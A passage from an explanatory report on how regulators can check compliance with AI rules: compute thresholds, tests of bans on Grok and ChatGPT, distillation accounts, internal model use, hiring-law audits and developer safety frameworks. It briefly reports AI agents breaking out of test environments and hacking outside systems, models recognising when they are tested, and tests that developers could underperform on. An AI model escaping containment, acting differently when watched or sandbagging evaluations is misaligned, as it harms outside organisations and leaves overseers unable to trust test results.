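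Most developers of leading models also keep their compute secret, so analysts would have to use outside estimates. If those estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP could appear anywhere between 4.5 × 10²⁵ and 1.8 × 10²⁶. Errors that large would spread the spike across the whole table and beyond.

The remaining problem is that efficiency gains can look like avoidance. In a large sample, regulators could tell the two apart, because efficiency gains would shift the whole distribution of training compute downwards without leaving a gap just above the threshold. In a sample of a few models, a developer that stopped at 9 × 10²⁵ operations because its new algorithm needed no more looks the same as one that stopped there to avoid paperwork. The first developer may also have created the algorithm to avoid the paperwork.

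Analysts could strengthen the test by comparing developers with revenue above and below $500 million. The smaller ones face lighter duties in California, so they have less reason to bunch at 10²⁶. A spike that moved when legislators moved the threshold would be even stronger evidence of avoidance, because a preference for round numbers would not explain it. Neither comparison is practical until developers disclose their training-compute figures.

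### Anthropic's figures

In December 2026 one large developer, Anthropic, disclosed a little about the compute used to train its Claude models. Its chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Kaplan attributes the models' progress mainly to better algorithms. The figure includes the later stages of training as well as pre-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

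Epoch AI estimated that frontier training compute had grown by a factor of 4.8 a year since 2020. At that rate, a developer whose largest model used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024 would pass 10²⁷ by the end of 2026. That is very different from what Kaplan's statement suggests, but the comparison is loose because the trend follows the largest models and the statement covers "most" of one company's models. Someone replying to backslashN guessed that the largest Claude models did exceed 10²⁶.

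Kaplan's statement gives little support to the idea that Anthropic trained smaller models to avoid the law. Models sized for that purpose would bunch just under the threshold, but Kaplan writes that many used "considerably less" compute. Developers also have a financial reason to train smaller models. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of a 10²⁶ run at around $100 million, so a developer that halves its compute saves tens of millions of dollars, probably far more than it would spend on a safety report. However, Kaplan did not publish a figure for each model, so nobody can plot where the models fall relative to the threshold.

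The statement is worse news for regulators than bunching just below the threshold would be. Some models that set new performance records are below California's threshold for a "frontier model" even though their developer may have done nothing to avoid it. The threshold misses them because they needed less compute than lawmakers expected. Analysts who relied on public estimates would have wrongly placed some of these models above the threshold, which could have looked like a failure to report.

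backslashN draws a further conclusion about international agreements. The AI Futures Project's plan assumed that countries could safely publish better algorithms, because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. But if 10²⁶ FLOP is enough for a leading model, a few thousand H100s could train one in two years, at a site too small for satellite searches to find reliably.

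### What the EU has learned from notifications

The AI Office has been collecting notifications since August 2025. The European Commission says it has received information from providers of the most advanced models and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they assess and reduce risks. Most of the relevant providers have signed the EU's code of practice. The Commission prefers to start with these talks and use its formal powers only when they aren't enough.

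The Commission's account omits the number of notifications and the models they covered, so outsiders can't compare them with other records. The AI Act calls for a public list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade-secret protection. With that list, analysts could repeat the comparison that worked for customs data. They would take every model that public databases put above 10²⁵ FLOP, remove those not offered in the EU, and check which of the rest are missing from the list.

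A missing model would only be a lead, because the public estimate may be too high, as Kaplan says it usually is for Claude, or the developer may have persuaded the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. The AI Office can settle the matter with an information request, which outsiders can't send. The comparison would also miss any model whose compute the public databases underestimate. Under-reporting is most likely to go unnoticed in these cases because the public estimate agrees with the developer's own figure.

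### Replacing the threshold or adding to it

A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, so a regulator can ask questions while there is still time to change the plan. Other measures become available only during training or after it.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, which can change a model's abilities a great deal. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, according to Radar Digital, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability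 tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

Kaplan also warns that a limit on pre-training alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could create new safety risks. That would be displacement within a single company, from the stage the limit covers to one it doesn't. Compute thresholds that count both stages, as the EU's and California's do, are better in this respect. A limit based on loss would also be hard to enforce, because companies measure loss on different texts and a model's loss can vary from one text to another.

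Kaplan would test what finished models can do, how well they can escape monitoring, and how much of AI development AI itself does, and would also place independent evaluators inside the companies. These tests measure what regulators care about more directly than FLOP counts do. But the results depend on how hard the tester tries, so a developer that wants a low score could try less. Outside evaluators would have to run the tests themselves or closely watch the developer run them.

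California may also reduce its reliance on the threshold. In November 2026, the Governor's office recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and allow officials to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. If the legislature agrees, a developer would gain less by staying under 10²⁶, because fewer duties would begin there.

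SB 53's reporting threshold, like its compute threshold, can leave cases out. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and the state said that the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

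None of these proposals would reveal a false compute figure, but a smaller proposal might. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests that companies publish how they divide their compute among different kinds of work. Suppose a developer owns the equivalent of 500,000 H100s and says a tenth of its capacity went into training one model over 90 days. At 40% utilisation, that comes to about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If it had told a regulator that the model used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, one of its two statements would need correcting.

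## Testing whether bans on access and deployment hold

A ban on a product, or on something the product does, is easier to check than a compute threshold, because outsiders can test the product but can only estimate the compute figure in the developer's own records. A regulator, journalist or researcher can use the service as an ordinary customer would, make requests that the rule should block, and record the responses.

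A test of a ban measures the share of forbidden requests that get through. The amount of forbidden activity also depends on how many people make such requests, and usually only the company knows that.

### The cars that passed in the laboratory

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment into three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. One Volkswagen emitted about 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another emitted about 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagen models had passed the official test, in which a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published schedule of speeds.

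Volkswagen wrote software that detected when a car was being given an official emissions test. According to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency sent the company in September 2015, the software checked the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. It switched the emission controls fully on when these matched the test and turned them down on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

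The outside road tests found the discrepancy but did not prove any of this. Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for repair. California regulators tested recalled cars, found that they still polluted too much and kept asking why. Volkswagen admitted the truth only after American authorities refused to approve its models for the next year.

Online services can recognise testers too, because requests from a government network, or from an account that sends only forbidden prompts, look different from ordinary use. Recent AI models also often recognise when someone is testing them, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

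### Designing the test

A tester should use accounts that look ordinary, pay for them as an ordinary customer would, mix forbidden requests with harmless ones, and give no warning. The rest of the test's design depends on how the restriction might fail.

Companies often apply different rules by country, age, subscription and point of access (a website, an app or a social network). A tester who varies one of these at a time can find out which restriction fails. Testing 20 prompts for each combination of three countries, free and paid accounts, and four points of access takes 480 requests.

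Repeating a prompt matters because a chatbot can answer it differently each time. A filter that fails on one request in a hundred has about a 90% chance of passing ten tries in a row, and a tester needs about 300 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail. If people make a million such requests a day, that filter lets through about 10,000 of them. Three hundred tries from one account are weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because the company may treat every request from that account alike.

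The tester should repeat the whole test on different dates, since a company can tighten a filter in the week of an announcement and loosen it later. Sending the same prompts to rival services shows whether blocking those prompts is feasible. Sending them before the rule takes effect provides the baseline needed to measure how much the rule changed the service's responses.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

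On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. Access returned at the end of the month, after OpenAI responded. A tester with an ordinary Italian connection would have found that the block worked, but users could get round it with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country. OpenAI would have seen them as users in France or Germany, for example, so recorded use in Italy could have fallen to zero while some people there kept using ChatGPT.

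Outsiders couldn't count those users, so economists looked for indirect evidence. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, examined Google searches about VPNs and the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. They used a statistical model fitted to other EU countries to predict what both would have been in Italy without the ban. On the first working day, Italian search interest in VPNs was 52 points above the prediction on what amounts to a 100-point index. The gap averaged 21 points over the week and faded within days. Use of ordinary Tor connections barely changed, but use of "bridges", which are harder for websites to recognise and block, rose by roughly a tenth.

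Kreitmeir and Raschky had data on searches for VPNs but no daily data on VPN use. Searches may have declined because people had found a way in, as the paper suggests, or because they had given up.

The second place to look for a trace was developers' output, which should have changed if they relied on ChatGPT and really lost access to it. Economists compared Italian developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with developers in countries that had no ban. This design, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison countries from the change in Italy, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both.

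An early version of *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) examined software releases by developers who listed an employer or other organisation. On an average day, about 2.4% of them published a release. In the first two working days of Italy's ban, that share fell by about 1.0 percentage point in Italy and rose by 0.2 points in the comparison countries. The 1.2-point difference is half the usual rate, and the study became known for this 50% fall. However, three other measures of the same developers' activity showed no clear effect, and neither did any measure for developers without an affiliation.

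The 2024 version, which replaced the earlier one and covered more than four times as many developers, found no significant overall change in output. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied a much longer period and found a fall in output.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 8,193 | About 36,000 | 88,022 |
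| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | Two working days before and two during the ban | Four working days before and four during | Eight weeks before, four during, four after |
| Main result | Releases by affiliated developers down by half | No overall change in output | Output down 6.4% during the ban |

The findings on beginners also differ. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced developers briefly did slightly more and better work without ChatGPT, while Bonabi and colleagues found that access helped novices' productivity most. Four days may be too short to measure software work, which moves in cycles of writing, testing and review, so the longer study is the better guide. But a longer period also leaves more time for other changes in Italy to affect the results.

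A fall in output is evidence that the ban took ChatGPT away from a good number of people. No fall would have been ambiguous, because developers might have got round the ban, switched to GitHub's Copilot, which stayed available, or never needed ChatGPT much. Those who got round it also dilute the measured effect:

measured effect = effect on those who lost access × (1 − share who got round the ban)

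If a fifth of the affected developers got round the ban, the measured fall of 6.4% implies a fall of 8% among the rest. If half did, it implies 12.8%. Bonabi and colleagues tried to limit the problem by measuring only the first week, before many people had time to adapt, and found a fall of 8.7%. We would expect a bigger effect in the first week if more people found ways round the ban later, but the two estimates are within each other's margins of error.

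Italy's ban on ChatGPT probably reduced use, and some people evaded it, but the data can't show what share of users did. OpenAI could have estimated this better by looking for Italian accounts that started connecting from abroad on 1 April.

### What Grok still did after the curbs

Users could reach Grok, xAI's chatbot, through its public account on the social network X or through its own website, app and image generator, Grok Imagine. From late December 2025, X users asked the public account to undress people in photographs. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) reported that the account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimated that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number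 of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. Because the posts were public, they could be counted, which gave a baseline of about 200,000 sexualised images a day.

X then restricted the feature twice. By 9 January 2026, people needed a paid subscription to make images on X, but anyone could still make them in the separate Grok app, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On 14 January, X said it had "implemented technological measures" to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Ofcom, the British media regulator, had opened an investigation on 12 January. It called such measures "a welcome development" and kept investigating (Ofcom, 2026).

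Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine journalists tested the announcement, and the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the details. The reporters, in the United States and Britain, uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked Grok for sexualised or humiliating versions. They told it that the pictures were of friends, colleagues or strangers who had not consented. The last column of the table is a standard 95% interval, added here to indicate how much the results could vary by chance.

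| Round | Requests | Sexualised images | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% | 70–90% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% | 53–80% |

In 31 of the 45 successful first-round requests, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined identical or nearly identical requests, so a chatbot could evidently recognise and block them.

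The fall from 82% to 67% is weak evidence of improvement, because a gap that large would appear about one time in ten if nothing had changed. Reuters had also alerted X and xAI by asking them for comment five days before the second round. The companies did not answer questions about whether they had changed anything between the rounds.

Not all the failed requests count as blocks. Only seven of the 24 across both rounds produced a message calling the request inappropriate. Others got no response, a generic error or a picture of someone else, and in those cases an outside tester can't tell a deliberate filter from a fault.

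A single test would have been misleading. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reports that Grok did not produce a sexual image when Euronews asked for one on 20 January, and replied that xAI had put blocks in place. At the rates Reuters measured, a single request would fail 18% to 33% of the time anyway. Grok's description of its own filters is no better evidence than the company's announcement.

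The curbs worked on Grok's public account, but people could still make the kind of image that had caused the outrage by other routes. Reuters found that the account no longer produced the same flood of images. According to Desmarais, however, the European non-profit AI Forensics found that users could avoid the restrictions by going to Grok's website or to Grok Imagine. It analysed 2,000 user conversations from 19 January and found that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity, though this doesn't show how many requests failed. LBC reports that Guardian journalists asked Grok Imagine to put clothed women in bikinis and received videos of them undressing.

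Some of the remaining routes may also be harder for regulators to reach. Ofcom has warned that current British law restricts action against standalone chatbots, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*.

In June 2026 a WIRED investigation still found sexualised fakes of famous women on Grok, and xAI removed the links WIRED had uncovered, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). A company that deletes only what a tester reports will pass a repeat of the same test, so testers need to run new searches each round.

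In October Ofcom said that some X users who had not verified their age could still reach pornography, and that X had since changed its systems. X said in its first quarterly report that it had met its agreed targets for reviewing reports of suspect content faster, but Ofcom remained concerned about how it handled illegal hate and terrorist content (both points are from The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026). A platform can review reports faster without removing more illegal posts.

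The EU requires large platforms to assess the risks of their services each year, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok as a risk. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". A separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December 2026, too recently for anyone to have tested it.

Testing will be harder for the worst material, because the tester could break the law by asking for it. Reuters did not request full nudity or explicit sex acts, the kind of image that American law on intimate fakes may cover. Its results show that Grok made images despite a lack of consent, but not that it would have made every kind of image the law forbids. To check for the rest, a regulator needs legal authority to test or access to the company's records. Ofcom can demand such records, and firms that answer late or inaccurately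 can face fines.

### Accounts that should not exist

Some access bans come from the companies themselves. Anthropic, for example, restricts access to Claude by region, which excludes Chinese AI companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three of them, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic alleges that they used the answers to train their own models by distillation. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published its report. The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had also found ways around OpenAI's restrictions.

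Anthropic's figures work out at about 670 exchanges per account, which a keen programmer could reach in a few weeks. A per-account limit low enough to catch many of these users would also annoy many honest customers. The pattern is easier to see across accounts, for instance when thousands of them share payment details, are active at the same hours or send variations on the same questions.

The total is also small for AI training. If an average exchange contained 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would contain 16 billion, about a thousandth of the text on which Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B. Distillation needs less data because a model learns more from a strong model's good answers than from the same amount of ordinary text, so a provider can't rely on volume alone to detect it.

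In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made a broader accusation in an advisory that named the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, according to Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026). The advisory listed the American models each company had targeted and how the requests were disguised, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop quotes the agencies' claim that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy.

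China has rejected such accusations. According to PC Gamer, its embassy in Washington called an earlier one, made in a White House memo in April, "pure slander". In reply to another, it said in a statement quoted by TechRadar that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights".

Anthropic is in a good position to know that an account gave false details, but linking the account to a particular company is harder, and outsiders can't check how Anthropic did it. Showing that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy would require evidence from inside them about how they trained their models. Anthropic calls distillation a "widely used and legitimate training method", and leading labs use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic alleges that these companies' use of it breached its terms of service and regional restrictions.

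An outside tester could try to open an account from China, or buy access from a reseller, and record how often it worked. That would measure how well a provider guards its sign-up page, but not how many people had already got in. The figure of 24,000 covers only the accounts that Anthropic found. Italy's authority faced the same difficulty, but the users there were individuals looking for a chatbot. A company that wants millions of answers leaves a larger pattern, which a provider can look for by searching its own logs for accounts that behave alike.

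### Models that only the developer uses

Outsiders can test a model only if they have access to it. A developer can finish a model, let its own staff and software use it for months, and release it later or never. A rule that takes effect at public release doesn't apply to this internal use. This gap is wider in the EU than in California, whose law also covers unreleased models.

Internal use of a model can carry much of the risk. Staff may use a version without the filters that protect the public, and may give it access to the company's code and computers. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, describes safety as increasingly dependent on auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. A rule that applies only from public release leaves all of this to the developer while the model is used only internally.

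A stricter release rule could lengthen the time a developer uses a model internally before releasing it. Suppose a developer used to release models two months after its staff started using them, and a new testing requirement delays release to eight months. The company would look more cautious in public because it would launch fewer models. But if staff started using each model as early as before, the model would run for six more months without the duties that come with release.

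A regulator could detect this by asking for the date of first internal use as well as the release date, and checking the answer against other records. The most useful records are the logs of the chips that run the model. As in the search for undeclared training, the regulator can take the total chip-hours and subtract those the developer attributes to serving customers and to declared training. What remains is research, internal use and idle time. A breakdown by model would narrow this down and reveal any model that is heavily used but has no customers.

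Many companies log which tool wrote or changed a piece of code, so their records can also show when an unreleased model has been used for that work. Employees know which models they use, and evaluators who work inside a company can see the same tools. Outsiders sometimes learn about internal use from an incident, as when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. But a developer whose models cause no trouble outside the company could use them for a year without any outsider noticing.

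## Checking published safety frameworks and audits against practice

Developers hold the logs showing how they use their unreleased models, along with most of the other information that safety rules depend on. Lawmakers have responded by requiring companies to publish accounts of their own conduct, sometimes signed by an auditor. The best-documented test of this approach is a New York City law on hiring software, under which very few employers have published anything.

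### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. They must tell candidates about the tool, have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and publish the results, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains.

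Auditors mainly calculate an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects members of one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5 if it publishes the figure, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

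In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates, searching as a job seeker would. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

These figures are consistent with widespread lawbreaking but don't prove it. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means its output must be the only factor, outweigh every other factor or overrule a human's conclusion. Employers decide whether their own tools meet this test and don't have to disclose their decision. A company with no audit report on its careers page may have no such software, may give the software's scores less weight than interviews, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

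The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers had a duty to post, which nobody knows:

| Share of employers using a covered tool | Employers with a duty to post | Compliance rate if 18 posted |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 90% |
| 20% | 78 | 23% |
| 50% | 196 | 9% |
| 80% | 313 | 6% |

The table assumes that the students found every report and that nobody posted one unnecessarily. The 5% row is hard to believe for large employers, many of which use screening software, but it is more plausible if the software is only advisory.

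### Two reviews of the same 32 companies

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the city's AI hiring law. The audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and its inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

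*NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the auditors re-examined 32 companies the department had already checked and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance where the department had found one. If all 17 were real violations, the department's detection rate was at most 6%. The auditors called the cases potential because they faced the same obstacle as the students. The comparison is good evidence that the department missed things it could have seen, but it doesn't give the number of violators, because one company can account for several instances and some may not be violations.

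The department mostly waited for complaints, and received two in the two years the audit covered. Applicants often don't know that software has screened them, according to the Comptroller's announcement (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025), so they don't know to complain. Some who try may not get through; three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department. The department has since agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

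The city has a similar problem with its own software. A later state audit criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A spokesperson replied that the city's latest annual report lists a record number of tools. Agencies may have bought more tools that year, or reported more of those they already had.

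### What the published audits contain

Wright and colleagues found that nearly all the posted audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fairly even-handed, but an employer that gets a bad result can also stop using the tool, decide that the law doesn't cover it or not post the report, any of which keeps the result from being published.

The city's rules also let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Auditors may leave out some of the historical data, such as a particular period, if they disclose the choice. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose company sells software for these audits, list data reliability and the choice of demographic groups among the problems they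 ran into.

Investigators could do better by finding out who uses the tools without asking the employers. Software vendors have customer lists, and a company's online application form often runs on the vendor's own web address. A customer list would identify the buyers, but the city would need hiring records to see how much weight they give the scores. Suppose an employer interviewed 150 of the 1,000 applicants who scored above a certain mark and three of the 1,000 who scored below it. The score is deciding who gets an interview, even if the employer's hiring policy calls the tool advisory.

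A cheaper remedy would be to require every employer above a certain size to either post an audit or declare that it uses no covered tool. An employer that did neither would then be in violation, and investigators could disprove a false declaration.

### Holding developers to their own promises

Laws on frontier AI developers have an advantage over the hiring law because there are few such developers and regulators know who most of them are. California's SB 53 requires the largest of them to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce potentially catastrophic risks. They must follow it and may not make misleading statements about whether they do.

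The law therefore turns a company's own promises into legal duties. Outsiders can check compliance by rewriting the framework as a list of conditions and actions, such as "if a model reaches this level of risk, we will apply these safeguards before release". They then look for evidence of when each condition was met and whether the company took the promised action.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke California's law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework requires. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), the framework requires special safeguards for such models, to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do.

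OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work towards a goal for a long time without supervision (Fortune). OpenAI said its tests had not found that ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, and that it had explained its interpretation in the safety report released with the model.

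The allegation is unproven, and the two sides disagree less about what OpenAI did than about what it had promised. The timing of the explanation matters because a framework restricts a company very little if the company can decide what a promise means on the day it would first apply. But the public record would look the same if the company had always meant the narrower reading and had worded the promise badly. Outsiders should at least judge each release against the version of the framework in force the day before, which means keeping dated copies.

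The case is also unusually easy to check because OpenAI published the high rating itself. Most conditions in these frameworks depend on tests that only the company runs. As with compute thresholds, a developer that never records a result above the threshold does not take on the duties that apply above it.

### The AI Office's first letters

The EU's AI Office can demand documents that a company has not published. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

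Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, told Euractiv that the Commission had written to AI developers to ask how they keep people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. The letters are a preliminary step before any formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

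The Commission can infer more from a missing training-data summary than New York City can from a blank careers page, because every provider of a general-purpose model has to publish a summary. The one exception is models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, which generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A missing summary for an older model may therefore be lawful.

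If a company doesn't answer a request for information, the Commission can send a second one, and can fine the company for ignoring that too. If this fine were much smaller than the fine for a serious breach, a company could gain by staying silent to hide the breach. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 1% of turnover for withholding information and 3% for breaking the main rules. However, Article 101 of the AI Act sets a 3% maximum for both, and for incomplete or misleading answers.

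In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. They gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to the news outlet Rapporteur, cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

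Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. It generally exempts testing before a model's release, so the breakouts fell into a grey area, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The AI Office might receive complete and truthful answers and still have no power to act on them.

### What documents alone can establish

A document can prove that a company wrote something down by a certain date. Regulators can also catch careless mistakes by comparing documents. If a safety report gives a test date after the model's release, or the training compute in one file doesn't match the chip-hours in another, the discrepancy needs an explanation.

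Well-advised companies will leave few such mistakes. Wilson Sonsini tells its clients to make sure their compliance documents are "complete, up to date, and internally consistent". That is sensible advice for an honest company, and a dishonest one can follow it just as easily. Checking the AI Office's four safety questions properly would take evidence of another kind:

| Question | What the company can send | What would test the answer |
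|---|---|---|
| Can anyone steal the model? | A security policy | Hired experts who try to steal it |
| Do outside evaluators get enough access? | Contracts with evaluators | The evaluators' own accounts, given separately |
| Does the company act on outside safety advice? | Minutes of a meeting | Changes in the model or its safeguards after the advice |
| Does it monitor use after release? | A description of the monitoring | Test accounts that misuse the model, to see whether anyone reacts |

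The AI Office has legal powers to do some of this checking. Rules in force since 10 August 2026 set out how developers must give it access to a model for evaluation and how it appoints independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Before August, the Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

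It also needs people. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the Office has more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, Christoph notes. Forty people could probably run tests like those in the table at a handful of leading developers. With more than 30 companies to cover, there would be little more than one person for each, and staff would mostly read documents instead of running tests.

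An open letter to EU leaders from Pour Demain and others, which Uuk summarises, argues that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations. It calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results. Research on taxes and pollution gives some idea of how much difference verification could make.

### Danish taxpayers

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment run with the Danish tax authority on about 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited the 2006 tax returns of a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The taxpayers did not know about the audits when they filed, so the results measure how they behaved when they expected ordinary enforcement.

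In Denmark, employers, banks and pension funds report wages, interest and benefits directly to the tax authority. For other income, such as profits from self-employment, the authority has only what taxpayers report themselves.

| Who reports the income | Share of all income | Share the auditors found undeclared |
|---|---|---|
| An employer, bank or other third party | About 95% | 0.3% |
| Only the taxpayer | About 5% | About 42% |

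Danes hid a little over 2% of their income overall, but about 42% of the income that no one else reported. The 42% is probably an underestimate, because auditors can't find every cash payment.

People with different kinds of income may also differ in honesty, but Kleven and colleagues found that taxpayers' social and economic characteristics explained much less of the evasion than whether a third party reported the income. The following year, they sent letters to randomly selected employees warning of a possible or certain audit. The letters raised the income that people reported themselves but had almost no effect on the income that third parties reported, since there was hardly any evasion left to deter.

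AI developers' compute is like wages in some ways, because a regulator can check it against other companies' records, in this case by collecting them from chip sellers, cloud providers and electricity companies. Safety testing is much more like the profits of a self-employed builder, because the company designs the test, runs it, interprets the score, writes the report and has the only copy of the result. Large developers differ from the Danish taxpayers in the experiment, and they risk scandal as well as fines. Still, the experiment is a strong reason not to treat accurate reporting in one area as evidence of accurate reporting in another. It also suggests that an extra source of information can be more useful to a regulator than a general impression of a company's character.

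### Who pays the auditor in Gujarat

Independent audits are supposed to provide an additional source of information, but their reliability depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat requires certain factories to have their pollution measured by private auditors. Before 2009, each factory picked its own auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it directly, so an auditor who reported high pollution could lose the customer.

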